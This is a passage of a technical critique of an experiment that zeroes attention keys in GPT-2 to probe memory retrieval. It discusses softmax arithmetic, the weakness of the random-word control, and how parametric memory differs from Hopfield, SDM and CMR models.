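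Zeroing a key sets its softmax input to 0, not its weight, so Dinh and colleagues are not quite right to describe a zeroed key as one that no word attends to. In the three-token example, zeroing the second key changes the inputs from 2, 3 and 1 to 2, 0 and 1, and the second token keeps 9% of the weight. If the inputs were −2, −3 and −4, zeroing that key would raise its weight from 24% to 87% (own arithmetic). Since more than half of GPT-2's softmax inputs are negative, zeroing a key in GPT-2 would often increase attention to the word it was meant to hide. Masking the word, as the causal mask does for later tokens, would avoid this.

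The random words are also a weak control. Keywords are rare and informative, while a random sample contains many common words, so losing keywords should hurt recall whether or not they have a special role in retrieval. In the method that ranks words by their keys, the chosen words have unusually large key entries in the heads under test, so zeroing them is a bigger change. Equally rare words with keys of similar norm would be a better comparison.

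A more basic difference between this study and the memory models in the earlier sections is where the memories are stored. The language models learned the books during training, so the text they reproduce is stored in their parameters, and attention gathers the clues in the prompt that let them continue it. In SDM, Hopfield networks and CMR, the stored patterns are the tokens the head can attend to. To test that kind of memory, the experiment could be repeated with a prompt that contains several passages of new text, followed by a cue from one of them. To test encoding specificity as well, the cue would have to match the wording of the stored passage in some trials and paraphrase it in others.
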